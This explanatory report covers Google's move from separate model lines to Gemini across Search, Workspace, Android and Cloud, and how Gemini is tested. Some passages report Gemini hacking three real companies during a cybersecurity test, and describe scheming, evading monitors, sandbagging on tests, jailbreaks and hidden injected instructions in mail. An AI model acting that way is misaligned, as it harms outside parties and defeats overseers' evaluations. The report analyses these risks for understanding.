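# One Gemini model line serving Search, Workspace, Android and Google Cloud

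## Which models ran Google's products before Gemini?

Gemini is a family of AI models, in different sizes and versions, that Google develops as one programme and runs in most of its products. Before Google released the first Gemini models in December 2023, its products ran on several separate lines of models that different teams had built at different times. The search engine used BERT and MUM, the chatbot Bard used LaMDA and then PaLM 2, and other models handled pictures and speech.

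### The four product groups

Google Search earns about half the revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company. In the third quarter of 2026, search and related services brought in $63.35 billion of Alphabet's $127.58 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Language models help Search find and order web pages, and they also write answers. Some of those answers are AI Overviews, summaries that appear above or among the ordinary results. Others appear in AI Mode, a conversational form of Search in which the generated answer is the main result. Sundar Pichai, who runs both Google and Alphabet, treated the two as a single search experience in *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026). AI Mode queries are about three times as long as traditional searches, Kanchwala reported in *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*.

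Workspace is Google's office software, which includes Gmail, Docs, Sheets, Slides and the video-meeting service Meet. A language model in Workspace drafts and rewrites text, summarises documents and helps to organise spreadsheets. Gmail had simpler writing features earlier. It gained Smart Reply, which offers short ready-made responses, in 2017, followed by Smart Compose, which suggests words as the user types. In the year to May 2023, people used AI writing features in Workspace more than 180 billion times, according to Google's (2023) summary of that month's I/O, its annual developer conference.

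Android is Google's operating system for phones, and many other manufacturers also install it. A language model for Android users can run in Google's data centres, which have room for a large model, or on the phone itself, where a small model can work without an internet connection.

Google Cloud rents computing power, storage and AI models to businesses and software developers. Its revenue, which includes Workspace subscriptions, more than doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, reaching $30.71 billion. For several years, Cloud customers reached Google's models through the Vertex AI platform, which Google renamed Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform at its Cloud Next conference in 2026. Campus Technology's *Google Intros New Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026) called this a significant rebranding. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) used the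 new name in November, but most documents from before the change use the old one. The platform also offers more than 200 models, including Claude from Google's competitor Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Google just launched its agentic enterprise play* (2026). Cloud customers can therefore choose another company's model, unlike people using Search.

### How a language model becomes a product

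A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text, which it processes as tokens (words or parts of words). A model that generates text computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts.

Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage. Engineers run the model over an enormous body of text and compare its probabilities with the token that comes next at each point. If the model gave that token a probability p, its error is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. The training software then changes the parameters in small steps that lower the average error.

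Google's PaLM (Pathways Language Model) had 540 billion parameters, according to *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, Google's post announcing the PaLM paper (Narang and Chowdhery, 2022). Google trained it on 6,144 of its own AI chips, using web pages, books, Wikipedia, conversations and code. Only 22% of the text was in languages other than English, and only 5% of the material was code.

Post-training then shapes how the model answers and behaves. One form is fine-tuning, in which engineers continue training on a smaller, selected set of examples. The PaLM team fine-tuned their model on Python code and named the result PaLM-Coder. On a test of repairing broken C programs, 82.1% of its repaired programs compiled, compared with 71.7% for the best earlier system. The earlier system was a different model, so the gap does not measure the effect of fine-tuning alone. In another form of post-training,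 people judge the model's answers, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely.

Engineers save the parameters at intervals, and they can test, release or further train each saved state, called a checkpoint. Several teams can therefore start from the same pre-trained checkpoint, and one can turn it into a coding assistant while another turns it into a chatbot, without either repeating pre-training. Outside developers usually reach the finished model through an application programming interface (API). Their software sends text to Google's servers, where the model stays, and receives the model's output.

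### BERT, MUM and the older systems in Search

Search had used machine learning the longest. Google added a machine-learning spelling corrector in 2001 and RankBrain, the first deep learning system in Search, in 2015. RankBrain relates the words of a query to concepts. *How AI powers great search results* gives the example of someone asking for the title of the consumer at the highest level of a food chain. RankBrain helps Search return pages about apex predators, even though "consumer" more often means a shopper. Neural matching, introduced in 2018, compares a whole query with a whole page, so the two can match without sharing many keywords.

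Google brought BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) into Search in 2019. Unlike the pre-training described above, BERT's hides some words in a sentence and has the model predict them from the words on both sides. This produces a good numerical representation of the sentence's meaning, which is useful for ranking pages, but it does not train BERT to write answers. Google's example is the query "can you get medicine for someone pharmacy". Earlier systems largely ignored "for" and returned pages about filling a prescription. With BERT, Search could recognize that the person wanted to collect medicine for someone else. At launch, BERT helped with one in ten English searches in the United States, according to a Google statement in The Express Tribune's *Google search gets smarter so queries don't have to* (2019). It later came to play a part in almost every English query.

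In 2021 Google introduced MUM, the Multitask Unified Model, which could interpret and generate language and worked with both text and images. Google had trained it across 75 languages and called it a thousand times more powerful than BERT, without explaining what it had measured. MUM's early uses were narrow. It improved searches for information on COVID-19 vaccines, for instance, but at first Google did not use it for the general ranking of results. *An overview of SGE* (Venkatachary, 2023) reports that Google had used MUM in dozens of Search features by October 2023.

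Search ran on hundreds of algorithms and models, each with a particular job. Google usually added new models alongside the older ones instead of replacing them. So Google can change the model that writes answers in Search without changing the systems that rank web pages.

Google introduced written answers to Search in May 2023 as an experiment called the Search Generative Experience (SGE), which it later developed into AI Overviews. Venkatachary listed "an advanced version of MUM" and PaLM 2 among the models behind it. Google had trained these models for tasks specific to Search, especially finding web pages that support the answer's statements, and ran them alongside its ranking systems. It deliberately made the answers less conversational because its staff had found that the models made more mistakes when given more freedom to sound human, and that human evaluators were more likely to trust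 fluent answers and less likely to catch their errors. Google also trained SGE to avoid the first person and to add disclaimers to some health answers, and designed it to give no answer where reliable information was scarce.

### From LaMDA to PaLM 2

Google announced the Bard chatbot in February 2023, with a factual error in its publicity, and opened it to the public in March. Bard has since become the Gemini app, which Xinhua reported had reached 1 billion users by October 2026. Bard first ran on LaMDA, a model Google had built for dialogue, and later moved to a second model line, PaLM 2 (Tay, 2023, *Google's Search Generative Experience (SGE) is now available in Singapore*). The move was complete by 10 May 2023, when Google announced PaLM 2 at I/O, less than two months after Bard's public release.

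PaLM 2 was a family of models in four sizes, which *Introducing PaLM 2* (Ghahramani, 2023) lists from smallest to largest as Gecko, Otter, Bison and Unicorn. Ghahramani wrote that Gecko was light enough to run offline on a phone, but named no phone that shipped with it. Google offered several sizes to suit products with different needs for speed and cost.

Google said at I/O that PaLM 2 already powered more than 25 products and features, though another Google post, *25 Things We Announced at I/O*, put the number at nearly 25. Both counts include single features as well as whole products, so the number of separate products was probably much lower. In Workspace, PaLM 2 drafted text in Gmail and Docs and helped to organise Sheets. Google was selling these tools as Duet AI, and a companion product, Duet AI for Google Cloud, helped people build and run software on Google Cloud. Developers could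 use PaLM 2 itself through the PaLM API or Vertex AI.

Some uses needed more post-training than others, and Google made specialised versions of PaLM 2 for three fields. Codey, fine-tuned on source code, completed and explained code, fixed bugs and helped to move programs to newer systems. Google offered it to selected testers inside programming tools such as Android Studio. Sec-PaLM, for security, analysed scripts and helped to detect malicious ones. Med-PaLM 2 answered medical questions. *Google Research at I/O 2023* (Manyika and Dean, 2023) reported that it scored 86.5% on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and Google said that fine-tuning had cut inaccurate reasoning ninefold compared with the base model. An exam score is weak evidence about work with patients, and Google was cautious, planning to let only a small group of Cloud customers try the model in summer 2023.

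A model can also be adapted without changing its parameters. Project Tailwind, a notebook prototype, let people ask PaLM 2 questions about documents they had chosen. In this technique, called grounding, the software gives the model retrieved material, such as web pages or a user's files, to base its answer on.

Google's employees tried early versions of MakerSuite, a tool for testing prompts and the forerunner of AI Studio. Manyika and Dean wrote that this use sped up the development of PaLM 2.

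### The lines that stayed separate

PaLM 2 handled text, and Google had other model families for other media. Imagen generated images for Slides and Android wallpapers, and Cloud customers could use it through Vertex AI. Chirp, trained on 12 million hours of speech, transcribed speech in more than 100 languages. MusicLM generated short pieces of music from written descriptions. A product that needed both text and images, such as Workspace, therefore depended on at least two separately developed model families.

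Google and DeepMind, the London laboratory it had acquired in 2014, also duplicated each other's work on text models. DeepMind built the large language models Gopher and Chinchilla as research systems, and Google's PaLM team treated them as competitors. Narang and Chowdhery reported that PaLM beat the earlier results of a group of large models, including both of DeepMind's, on 28 of 29 English language tasks, and they compared the three directly on 58 further tasks. Both laboratories used thousands of chips to train these general-purpose models, with Gopher's training using up to 4,096 of Google's chips.

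Google ended that arrangement on 20 April 2023, when it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the team within Google Research whose work included the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models. According to The Next Web, the two groups had developed an internal rivalry. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, became head of the combined Google DeepMind, and Jeff Dean became Google's chief scientist. Pichai and Hassabis wrote in *Google DeepMind* that the first major project Dean would lead was a series of powerful multimodal models, which handle several kinds of material, such as text, images and sound. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) told staff that the work required greater speed, simpler decisions and close collaboration with Google's product teams. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*,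 described the merger as Google's latest attempt to avoid falling behind in AI.

Google was already training Gemini, its multimodal project, when PaLM 2 came out in May. Ghahramani wrote that Gemini would come in various sizes, "just like PaLM 2", so that Google could deploy it across different products, applications and devices. Google already used one family of text models for Bard, Workspace, Cloud and part of Search, and Gemini extended that practice. The larger change was that Google had designed Gemini from the start to handle more than text.

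## How did Gemini replace PaLM and the other model lines?

Google announced Gemini 1.0 on 6 December 2023, nearly seven months after PaLM 2, and moved its main AI products to the new family one at a time over roughly the next six months. Products often received a Gemini model and the Gemini name on different dates. Some of Google's other model lines continued separately.

### Gemini 1.0

*Gemini* (2023), Google's technical report on the model family, describes three sizes. Ultra was the largest, meant for the most complex tasks, and Google released it two months after the announcement. Pro cost less to run and answered faster. Nano was small enough for a phone and came in two versions, with 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters.

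Google's engineers made Nano by distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The smaller model learns what probability the larger one gave to each possible next token, as well as which token came next, so it learns more from each example than it would in ordinary pre-training. The engineers then stored each parameter in 4 bits, so the larger Nano model's parameters take up about 1.6 gigabytes.

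Google wanted one model family to replace several, so it trained Gemini on text, images, audio and video together. The risk was that such a model might be worse at each job than a specialised one. The Gemini team tested this with benchmarks. Gemini Ultra beat the best earlier results on 30 of 32, including all 20 that tested images, video or speech. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, it scored 90.04%, compared with 89.8% for human experts and 86.4% for the best earlier model. To get that score, Ultra worked through each question several times, for example 8 or 32, and the team took the most common answer if enough attempts agreed, a method that takes far more computing than answering once.

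These scores are weaker evidence for joint training than they look. The rival models also differed from Gemini in size, data and computing power, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of joint training. The scores also depended on the training data. When the team gave Ultra a hundred extra training steps on web pages related to a test called HellaSwag, its score on that test reached 96.0%, above the 92.3% they measured for OpenAI's GPT-4. The team considered such results too easy to influence and called for better tests. The first products ran on Pro and Nano rather than Ultra. Pro did better than GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model built to be cheap to run, and performed about as well as several of the strongest models of the time.

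### When each product changed

| Product | Models before Gemini | Early Gemini version | Date of the change | New name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | LaMDA, then PaLM 2 | 1.0 Pro | 6 December 2023 | Gemini, 8 February 2024 |
| On-device features on Android | PaLM 2 Gecko could run on a phone, but Google named no phone that used it | Nano | 6 December 2023 | None |
| Developer access (PaLM API and Vertex AI) | PaLM 2 | 1.0 Pro | 13 December 2023 | Vertex AI kept its name until 2026 |
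| Duet AI in Workspace | PaLM 2 | 1.0 Ultra, in a new chat service | 21 February 2024 | Gemini for Google Workspace, the same day |
| Duet AI in Google Cloud | PaLM 2, including Codey | 1.0 Pro, in chat | 14 March 2024 | Gemini for Google Cloud, 26 March 2024 |
| Generated answers in Search | MUM and PaLM 2 | A version customised for Search | Announced 14 May 2024 | AI Overviews, formerly SGE |

Google first put Gemini into Bard and Android phones. On the day of the announcement, it added a specially tuned version of Pro to Bard, but only in English. It did not offer Pro in Bard worldwide until February, so for about two months Bard must have used an older model for other languages. Nano arrived the same day as the announcement on Google's Pixel 8 Pro. Rakowski (2023) reported that it summarised recordings and suggested replies in the keyboard app. Running the model on the phone helped keep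 sensitive data there. In January 2024, Samsung's Galaxy S24 phones became the first from another large manufacturer to use Nano, along with Pro.

Google renamed Bard on 8 February 2024 and began selling access to Ultra through a subscription called Gemini Advanced. It renamed Duet AI for Workspace on 21 February. Pappu (2024) wrote in *New ways Google Workspace customers can use Gemini* that companies that had bought Duet AI moved automatically to Gemini Enterprise, at $30 per user per month. Google also added a $20 plan and a separate chat service that ran on Ultra. Pappu did not name the model behind the older writing tools or say when Google stopped using it. 9to5Google's *Google rebrands Duet AI in Workspace to Gemini* (2024) called the change a straightforward rebrand of existing features. Customers therefore saw the new name on 21 February, but Gmail may have stopped using PaLM 2 earlier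 or later.

The record is more precise for Google Cloud, which publishes dated release notes for its assistant. Duet AI in Google Cloud became generally available on 13 December 2023, a week after the Gemini announcement, but its chat did not run on Gemini 1.0 Pro until 14 March 2024. Google gave the product the Gemini name 12 days later. Google also updated the model that completes code as a programmer types on 14 March, but it listed this as a separate change and did not call the new model Gemini, so a product named Gemini may have contained a model from another line for a while.

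In April Google relaunched the programming part of the product as Gemini Code Assist, which Google Cloud described as the evolution of Duet AI for Developers. It also replaced Codey, the coding version of PaLM 2, according to *Google Showcases New Generative AI Coding Assistants to Take on GitHub Copilot* (2024).

Search was the last of the six. Reid (2024), in *Generative AI in Search*, announced a new Gemini model customised for Search as Google expanded AI Overviews. Search therefore moved to Gemini but still had its own version, as it had with MUM and PaLM 2.

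### The case for one family

In February 2026, Jeff Dean told the technology podcast Latent Space that Gemini began with a one-page memo he wrote, arguing that Google was "being stupid by fragmenting our resources". One group in Google Brain was building large language models, and other groups in Brain and Google Research were building multimodal ones. DeepMind had Chinchilla and also Flamingo, a model that handled text and images. Dean wanted to combine these efforts to train one model that would be multimodal from the start. He chose the name Gemini, Latin for "twins", because two laboratories were coming together.

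Dean told the story again in *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, a conversation among four of Gemini's leaders that The Transcript Desk published in 2026. This time he remembered the memo as half a page and said Google should probably release it. Both times, he complained that Google had divided its computing power and had split its best people and ideas among teams that hardly worked together.

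Brain's way of sharing out chips made the first problem worse. In *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, Patel's February 2025 interview with the two men, Shazeer, another of Gemini's leaders, said that each researcher had one credit for computing time and could pool it with other researchers. When the hosts of Latent Space put it to Dean that OpenAI had staked everything on one project while everyone at Google had a quota, he said he somewhat agreed.

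Dividing the chips among teams limited how capable each model could be. DeepMind had found in its work on Chinchilla that the best number of parameters and the best number of training tokens both grow with roughly the square root of the computing budget. If three teams share a budget equally, each can train a model with about 58% of the parameters and 58% of the tokens that one team could use with the whole budget (1/√3 ≈ 0.58). Google would pay the same for computing, but all three models would be weaker than the single model it could have trained.

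A very large training run also needs engineering that small teams would struggle to repeat. Google trained Ultra on so many chips, spread across several data centres, that some were always failing. Engineers usually handle failures by saving checkpoints to storage and restarting from the latest one. *Gemini* reports that its engineers instead kept spare copies of the model in the chips' memory and restarted from those. In the largest job, the share of running time spent on useful training rose from 85% to 97%. Shazeer argued on similar grounds that one unified team was much better than five small ones.

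Oriol Vinyals, who had led language-model work at DeepMind, said in a conversation published by The Transcript Desk that Google was already using many machine-learning models when Gemini started, and that one model stronger than their average would improve many products at once. It was less clear, he said, whether a single product could be built around one model. He also said that advances in larger Gemini models pass down to smaller ones. Google has repeatedly used distillation to transfer a Pro model's abilities to Flash, a faster and cheaper size introduced in May 2024, and a new Flash has tended to outperform the previous generation's Pro.

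There is also some evidence that general models can replace specialised ones. For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, Google used one system that wrote proofs in a formal language and another for geometry. A year later it used a single Gemini model, which Dean told Latent Space was roughly the production model with somewhat more computation. He expects general models to win "in most cases". Mathematics may be a favourable case, though, because answers and formal proofs are easy to check, which gives a clear training signal. All four speakers led the programme they were praising and spoke after it had done well.

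### What Google gave up

Shazeer also gave the clearest criticism of the arrangement. He told Patel that Gemini had been mostly top-down, which had increased collaboration and reduced duplicate work. But when leaders hand out the chips, he argued, every group has a reason to report that its work is going well and ask for more. Researchers have less reason to admit that an idea is failing and drop it, which he thought Brain's credit system had encouraged them to do. Shazeer had worked under both systems and wanted a mixture of the two, though he was away when Gemini began and returned to Google in 2024.

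Gemini relied a good deal on work from the separate lines. Its engineers used the Chinchilla method to decide how many tokens to train the largest models on. Its image processing drew on DeepMind's Flamingo and two Google models, CoCa and PaLI. The merger let one team use all of these results, which supports Dean's argument. But different groups had produced them while working in parallel, and nobody can count the ideas that a more centralised programme never tried.

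Teams that share a model also have to compete for its capacity. Dean told Latent Space that Google would like to train Gemini on data from 200 more languages, but that this would displace other abilities, such as programming in Perl. A team with its own model could make that choice for its own users, as the makers of Codey did, but a choice about Gemini affects everyone who uses it. Google can still train a Gemini model further for one field. Dean gave robotics as an example, but warned that the extra training might make the model worse at translation.

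Dean preferred to build models in pieces. For example, a small group that cared about Southeast Asian languages could train a module and attach it to the main model, and perhaps 100 teams around Google could work this way at once. That would restore some of the independence of the old model lines without dividing the main training run. Dean told Patel in 2025 that this approach was quite different from how Google was developing Gemini, and that the company would need evidence before changing.

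Customers also have to switch models when Google withdraws the one they use. An app that uses a model through an API specifies that model by name. If Google withdraws it, the developer has to choose a new one, rewrite any instructions that depended on how the old one behaved, and test the app again. Developers who had built on PaLM 2 had to do this to use Gemini, and they have had to do it again since. By December 2026 Google had discontinued every general-purpose Gemini model from versions 1.0 to 2.5, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was less than 21 months old.

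In finished products, Google switches the model itself. It moved the chat in Code Assist's predecessor to Gemini 1.0 Pro in March 2024, announced Code Assist with 1.5 Pro in April, and changed it to 1.5 Flash in June. These changes saved customers the work of upgrading, but the same question could get a different answer from one month to the next. Google Cloud did not let paying users of Code Assist in VS Code, a popular programming tool, choose the model themselves until December 2025. Separate model lines would not have prevented all of this, since Bard had also changed models soon after its release.

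The loss of internal alternatives may matter more. Before the merger, Google's PaLM team could compare its model with DeepMind's. Today, a product team that finds a fault in Gemini can try another size or an older version, but models in one family share data and training methods, so they are likely to share faults. Google can still compare Gemini with other companies' models, as it did with GPT-4 in 2023. It knows less about how those models were made, so it has more trouble explaining why one of them does better.

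### The models that stayed separate

By 2026 Gemini ran AI Mode, AI Overviews and the Gemini app, according to messages to staff from Pichai and Hassabis published in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. The messages also announced that Dean was leaving to start a company and that Koray Kavukcuoglu, another of Gemini's leaders, was taking over Google DeepMind from Hassabis. Despite Gemini's wide use, "one family" describes Google's general-purpose language models much better than its full range of models.

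The largest exception is the set of systems that rank pages in Search. Gemma, a series of smaller models, is a separate line in a weaker sense. Google released the first Gemma models in February 2024, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. Anyone can download Gemma's parameters and run the model on their own computers, whereas Google doesn't release the parameters of its main Gemini models. Pichai said Gemma had been downloaded more than 900 million times. Developers can keep using a Gemma model they have downloaded after Google moves to a newer one, so they avoid the forced migrations that come with an API. Gemma offers less protection against faults shared with Gemini, because Google builds both with much of the same technology.

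Google has been slow to bring its image and video models into the Gemini family. *Gemini* reported in 2023 that the new models could produce images directly, but when Google added image generation to Bard in February 2024, it used Imagen 2, from a separate line of image models. Eighteen months later, it released Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, better known as Nano Banana, which let people create and edit pictures with a Gemini model. Audio was not fully merged at first either, since a separate Google speech model processed it before Gemini 1.0 received it.

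Video generation took longer still to move into Gemini. Google had a separate model, Veo, that turned written descriptions into video. In 2026 it introduced Gemini Omni, which Kavukcuoglu described in the conversation published by The Transcript Desk as joint training of what Gemini and Veo had done separately. He hoped that a better understanding of text would also improve the video. Genie, a DeepMind model that generates virtual worlds people can move around in, has continued under its own name. When the interviewer asked whether Omni used the Genie research, Kavukcuoglu did not answer directly and talked about what a model of the world should be able to do.

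## How is a Gemini model tested before release?

Google tests a Gemini model several times before the public can use it. Developers test checkpoints during training. Other staff and outside experts test a release candidate, a checkpoint that Google may release. Product teams test the software they build around the model. A separate policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, covers severe risks such as help with weapons or cyberattacks.

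### Tests of the model

*Gemini*, the 2023 technical report, distinguishes tests by who runs them and why. Developers run development evaluations throughout pre-training and post-training, using academic benchmarks and tests designed inside Google. If a checkpoint gives too many harmful answers, they can change the training and test again. But if they keep adjusting a model against the same questions, they may raise its score without improving its behaviour on other questions.

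Assurance evaluations are meant to avoid that problem. A group outside the development team runs them, usually at the end of a training run or another milestone, to inform decisions about the model. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on a later generation, calls them held-out evaluations, meaning that the developers do not see the questions. The developers receive only general findings, so they can work on a weakness without fitting the model to the test.

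The assurance staff still work for Google, and their independence depends partly on where they sit in the company. In August 2026 the Russian technology site iXBT.com reported that 90 specialists who assess Gemini's risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones, would leave Google DeepMind in September for the division that handles public policy and government relations. The move separates them from the engineers whose models they judge, but puts them in a division that has its own reasons to want Google's models to look safe.

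In red-teaming, specialists inside Google attack the model to make it break safety policies or reveal security flaws. Google also automates some of these attacks, which lets it try far more prompts than people could write. People can still invent kinds of attack that the software does not try.

Google also asks independent experts to look for problems its own staff have missed. Outside groups had access to an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro for some weeks, but did not test the final one. Early testing gives Google time to act on what the groups find, but later training can introduce faults that weren't there for them to find.

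Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, which checks projects against Google's AI principles, reviews the evidence. It can consider things that test scores don't measure, such as whether a known weakness is acceptable in a particular release. Its members work for Google, so the review is not external.

Testing can itself cause harm. In September 2026, after a Wall Street Journal investigation, Google confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies during a cybersecurity test in May (Schoon, 2026, *Google confirms Gemini hacked into three companies during cybersecurity test months ago*). To measure how well a model can attack computers, testers have to give it tools and some freedom to act. If the test environment is not properly sealed, the model can use those tools against real companies.

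### Tests of the products

A model that passes these tests can still fail in a product. In Gmail, it might read a message containing hidden instructions from an attacker, and in Search, it might base its answer on an unreliable web page. Products also add their own instructions and filters, which can cause or prevent failures. Google therefore evaluates products as well as models, and *Gemini* gives Gemini Advanced as an example.

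Search has long had its own way of testing changes. Google pays quality raters to judge results against published guidelines and compare old and new versions side by side. Their ratings help Google judge a change but do not directly affect a particular page's ranking. Google also runs live experiments, in which a small share of users receive the new version and analysts compare their behaviour with other users'.

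Both methods have weaknesses when the product writes answers. Raters may miss mistakes in fluent answers, as evaluators of SGE did. Live experiments can miss them too, because a user who believes a false answer may leave as satisfied as one who received a true answer. These experiments also expose users to a model that is still being tested.

### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and the fourth, version 3.1, in April 2026. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that version 3.1 was still the newest in late September. The framework applies to models whose general abilities come close to or exceed those of Google's other models, so it would normally exclude small models such as Nano.

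Its main thresholds are critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if Google took no measures to reduce that risk. Version 3.1 added tracked capability levels for harm that would be significant but not severe.

| Risk | Critical capability level | Tracked capability level |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale | Gives the same people help with attacks that could cause significant harm |
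| Cyberattacks | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | None |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in specified high-stakes situations | None |
| Machine-learning research and misalignment | Acceleration: use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. Automation: the model can do the work of any Google team improving AI, at about the same cost | Stealth and situational awareness |

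For weapons and cyberattacks, the framework compares what people can do with the model to what they could do without any generative AI. Google therefore cannot dismiss a dangerous ability by pointing out that a competitor's model already provides it.

*Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, a Google DeepMind paper, explains the tests behind the last tracked level. These tests address the risk of scheming, in which a model knowingly and deceptively pursues a goal its developer did not intend. To scheme successfully, a model would need to understand its own situation and get around the people or software monitoring it. The researchers test for these two abilities and argue that a model without them very likely cannot scheme successfully once in use.

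This argument covers only models that fail the tests. If a model passes, Google needs another reason to think it's safe, such as evidence that monitoring would catch it. A failure is convincing only if the tests were hard enough to bring out the model's full ability and the model was trying to pass.

Google recommends stronger security for models that reach the critical levels for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. Version 3.1 raised that recommendation to Security Level 2+, which is meant to protect against insiders and attackers who do not work for a state. Anyone who stole such a model's parameters could run it without Google's filters, so tests of those filters would then offer little assurance of safety.

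### When Google tests again

Under the 2024 framework, Google aimed to repeat the tests each time its models' effective compute grew sixfold, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. If it grew tenfold a year, for example, a sixfold increase would take about nine months (log 6 ÷ log 10 ≈ 0.78 of a year). The three-month target would usually matter more for a model already in use.

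In February 2025, Google replaced those targets with a commitment to test its strongest models regularly. The framework also sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level. When a model crosses it, Google assumes that a model may reach the critical level in the foreseeable future, possibly before the next scheduled test. The gap between the two levels must be wider when tests are further apart, since a narrow gap gives little warning if abilities improve quickly.

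Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but did not reach the critical level. Google responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. A fixed testing interval alone would not have led to the extra tests, so the newer approach can be stricter when a model is close to the critical level. It is harder for outsiders to check, though, because "regularly" sets no date by which Google must have tested.

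Under version 3.1, checkpoints and versions count as the same model if their basic abilities come from the same foundational training run, so Google doesn't have to treat every small update as a new model. But post-training can considerably change what a model does, as PaLM-Coder showed, so two versions that count as one model may still need separate tests.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) applies the framework to a recent model, assessing it against the critical levels for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. The report includes independent outside testing in all three areas. It also discusses elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Testers who give a model poor instructions or too few tools may conclude that it lacks an ability it has.

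Google tested Argon's safeguards against misuse separately from its abilities. It checked whether the safeguards covered the dangerous requests they were meant to stop, and how well they resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around them. These results matter most for ordinary users, because Google gave some security specialists access without the usual safeguards and relied more on choosing trustworthy people.

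The report found no significant overall acceleration in AI research. Parts of the work were becoming automated, but humans remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google's internal index of model ability had risen steadily. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

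Google's conclusion depends heavily on that explanation. The acceleration level depends on whether AI has sped up progress, so Google had to decide what had caused Argon's unusually high score. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in late November Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. Both statements can be true, since AI could do a large part of the work while overall progress continued at its old rate. Together, though, they make the conclusion look less secure than the words "no significant acceleration" suggest.

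The report also sets out the scope and key assumptions of its assessment of loss of control, the risk that people could no longer direct or stop an AI system. Its section on weapons considers whether Argon might recognise a test and deliberately do badly. If a model did that, its score would understate what it can do. Better methods of drawing out a model's abilities might not solve this, because the model could recognise the improved test too.

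### How long testing takes

Google released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Counted from Argon's announcement on 30 September, the average gap between releases was about 16 days. A model's testing window runs from the completion of a release candidate to its first public use. These windows can overlap, so the gap between releases doesn't show how long each model was tested. If each model needed ten weeks of testing and Google released one every 16 days, about four would be in testing at any time (70 ÷ 16 ≈ 4.4).

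Google can also save time by reusing tests on a new model, which is fairly safe if the questions are still hard enough and have not entered the model's training data. Relying on an older model's results is riskier, even when the two models seem alike. Neon scored only one point above its predecessor, Gemini 4 Carbon, on Artificial Analysis's overall index. But on GDP.pdf, a test of visual reasoning, Neon scored 33.4% and Carbon 28.4% when both ran at high effort. The effort setting controls how much computation a model uses on an answer, and Neon's score fell to 28.0% at an even higher setting. A similar overall score therefore does not guarantee similar results on a dangerous task, and testers may need to try more than one effort setting.

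Google has disclosed a few periods connected with testing, but none of them is a complete testing window.

| Model | Period | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Announcement to public release | 64 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Outside groups' access to an early version | Some weeks, with no exact number |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Announcement to general release | 13 days |

Ultra is the clearest case of testing delaying a release. When Google announced the model on 6 December 2023, it said it was still completing safety checks, including red-teaming by outsiders, and would refine the model further before releasing it widely. Google could hold back Ultra, the largest model, without delaying Pro and Nano. It released Ultra to the public on 8 February 2024.

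Google was still training the model during the 64 days, so not all of that time was spent on testing. Testing of earlier versions had begun before the announcement, but the final version may have been ready only shortly before release. Google has not disclosed when it completed that version or how much of the delay each check caused.

Argon's release also came in stages. On 30 September, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the model was "rolling out soon". Google initially withheld it from the public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The first users were selected cyber defenders in Google's Fairwind Program (Kovacs, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, 2026). Google said the model had already found a critical vulnerability in software used by hospitals worldwide,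 which may help explain why defenders got Argon first.

On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu opened Argon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described Google's approach to the model's safety and security the same day. If Google released the checkpoint the defenders had used, the testing window was at least 13 days. It could have been much longer, since the checkpoint must have existed before Google gave it to the defenders.

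## Did haste cause the failures of Bard, the image generator and AI Overviews?

Between February 2023 and May 2024, Google launched three AI products whose mistakes quickly became public. The Bard chatbot gave wrong facts, the image generator in the Gemini app drew historical figures inaccurately, and AI Overviews repeated satire and forum jokes as advice. Haste contributed to Bard's failures and probably to the image generator's. It explains much less of what went wrong with AI Overviews, which Google had tested publicly for a year.

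### How tests miss faults

A test prevents a failure only if testers try an input that triggers the fault, recognise the output as wrong and persuade someone with the power to act. Haste makes all of this harder because testers try fewer inputs, reviewers spend less time on each answer, and managers with a launch date have more reason to accept a known problem.

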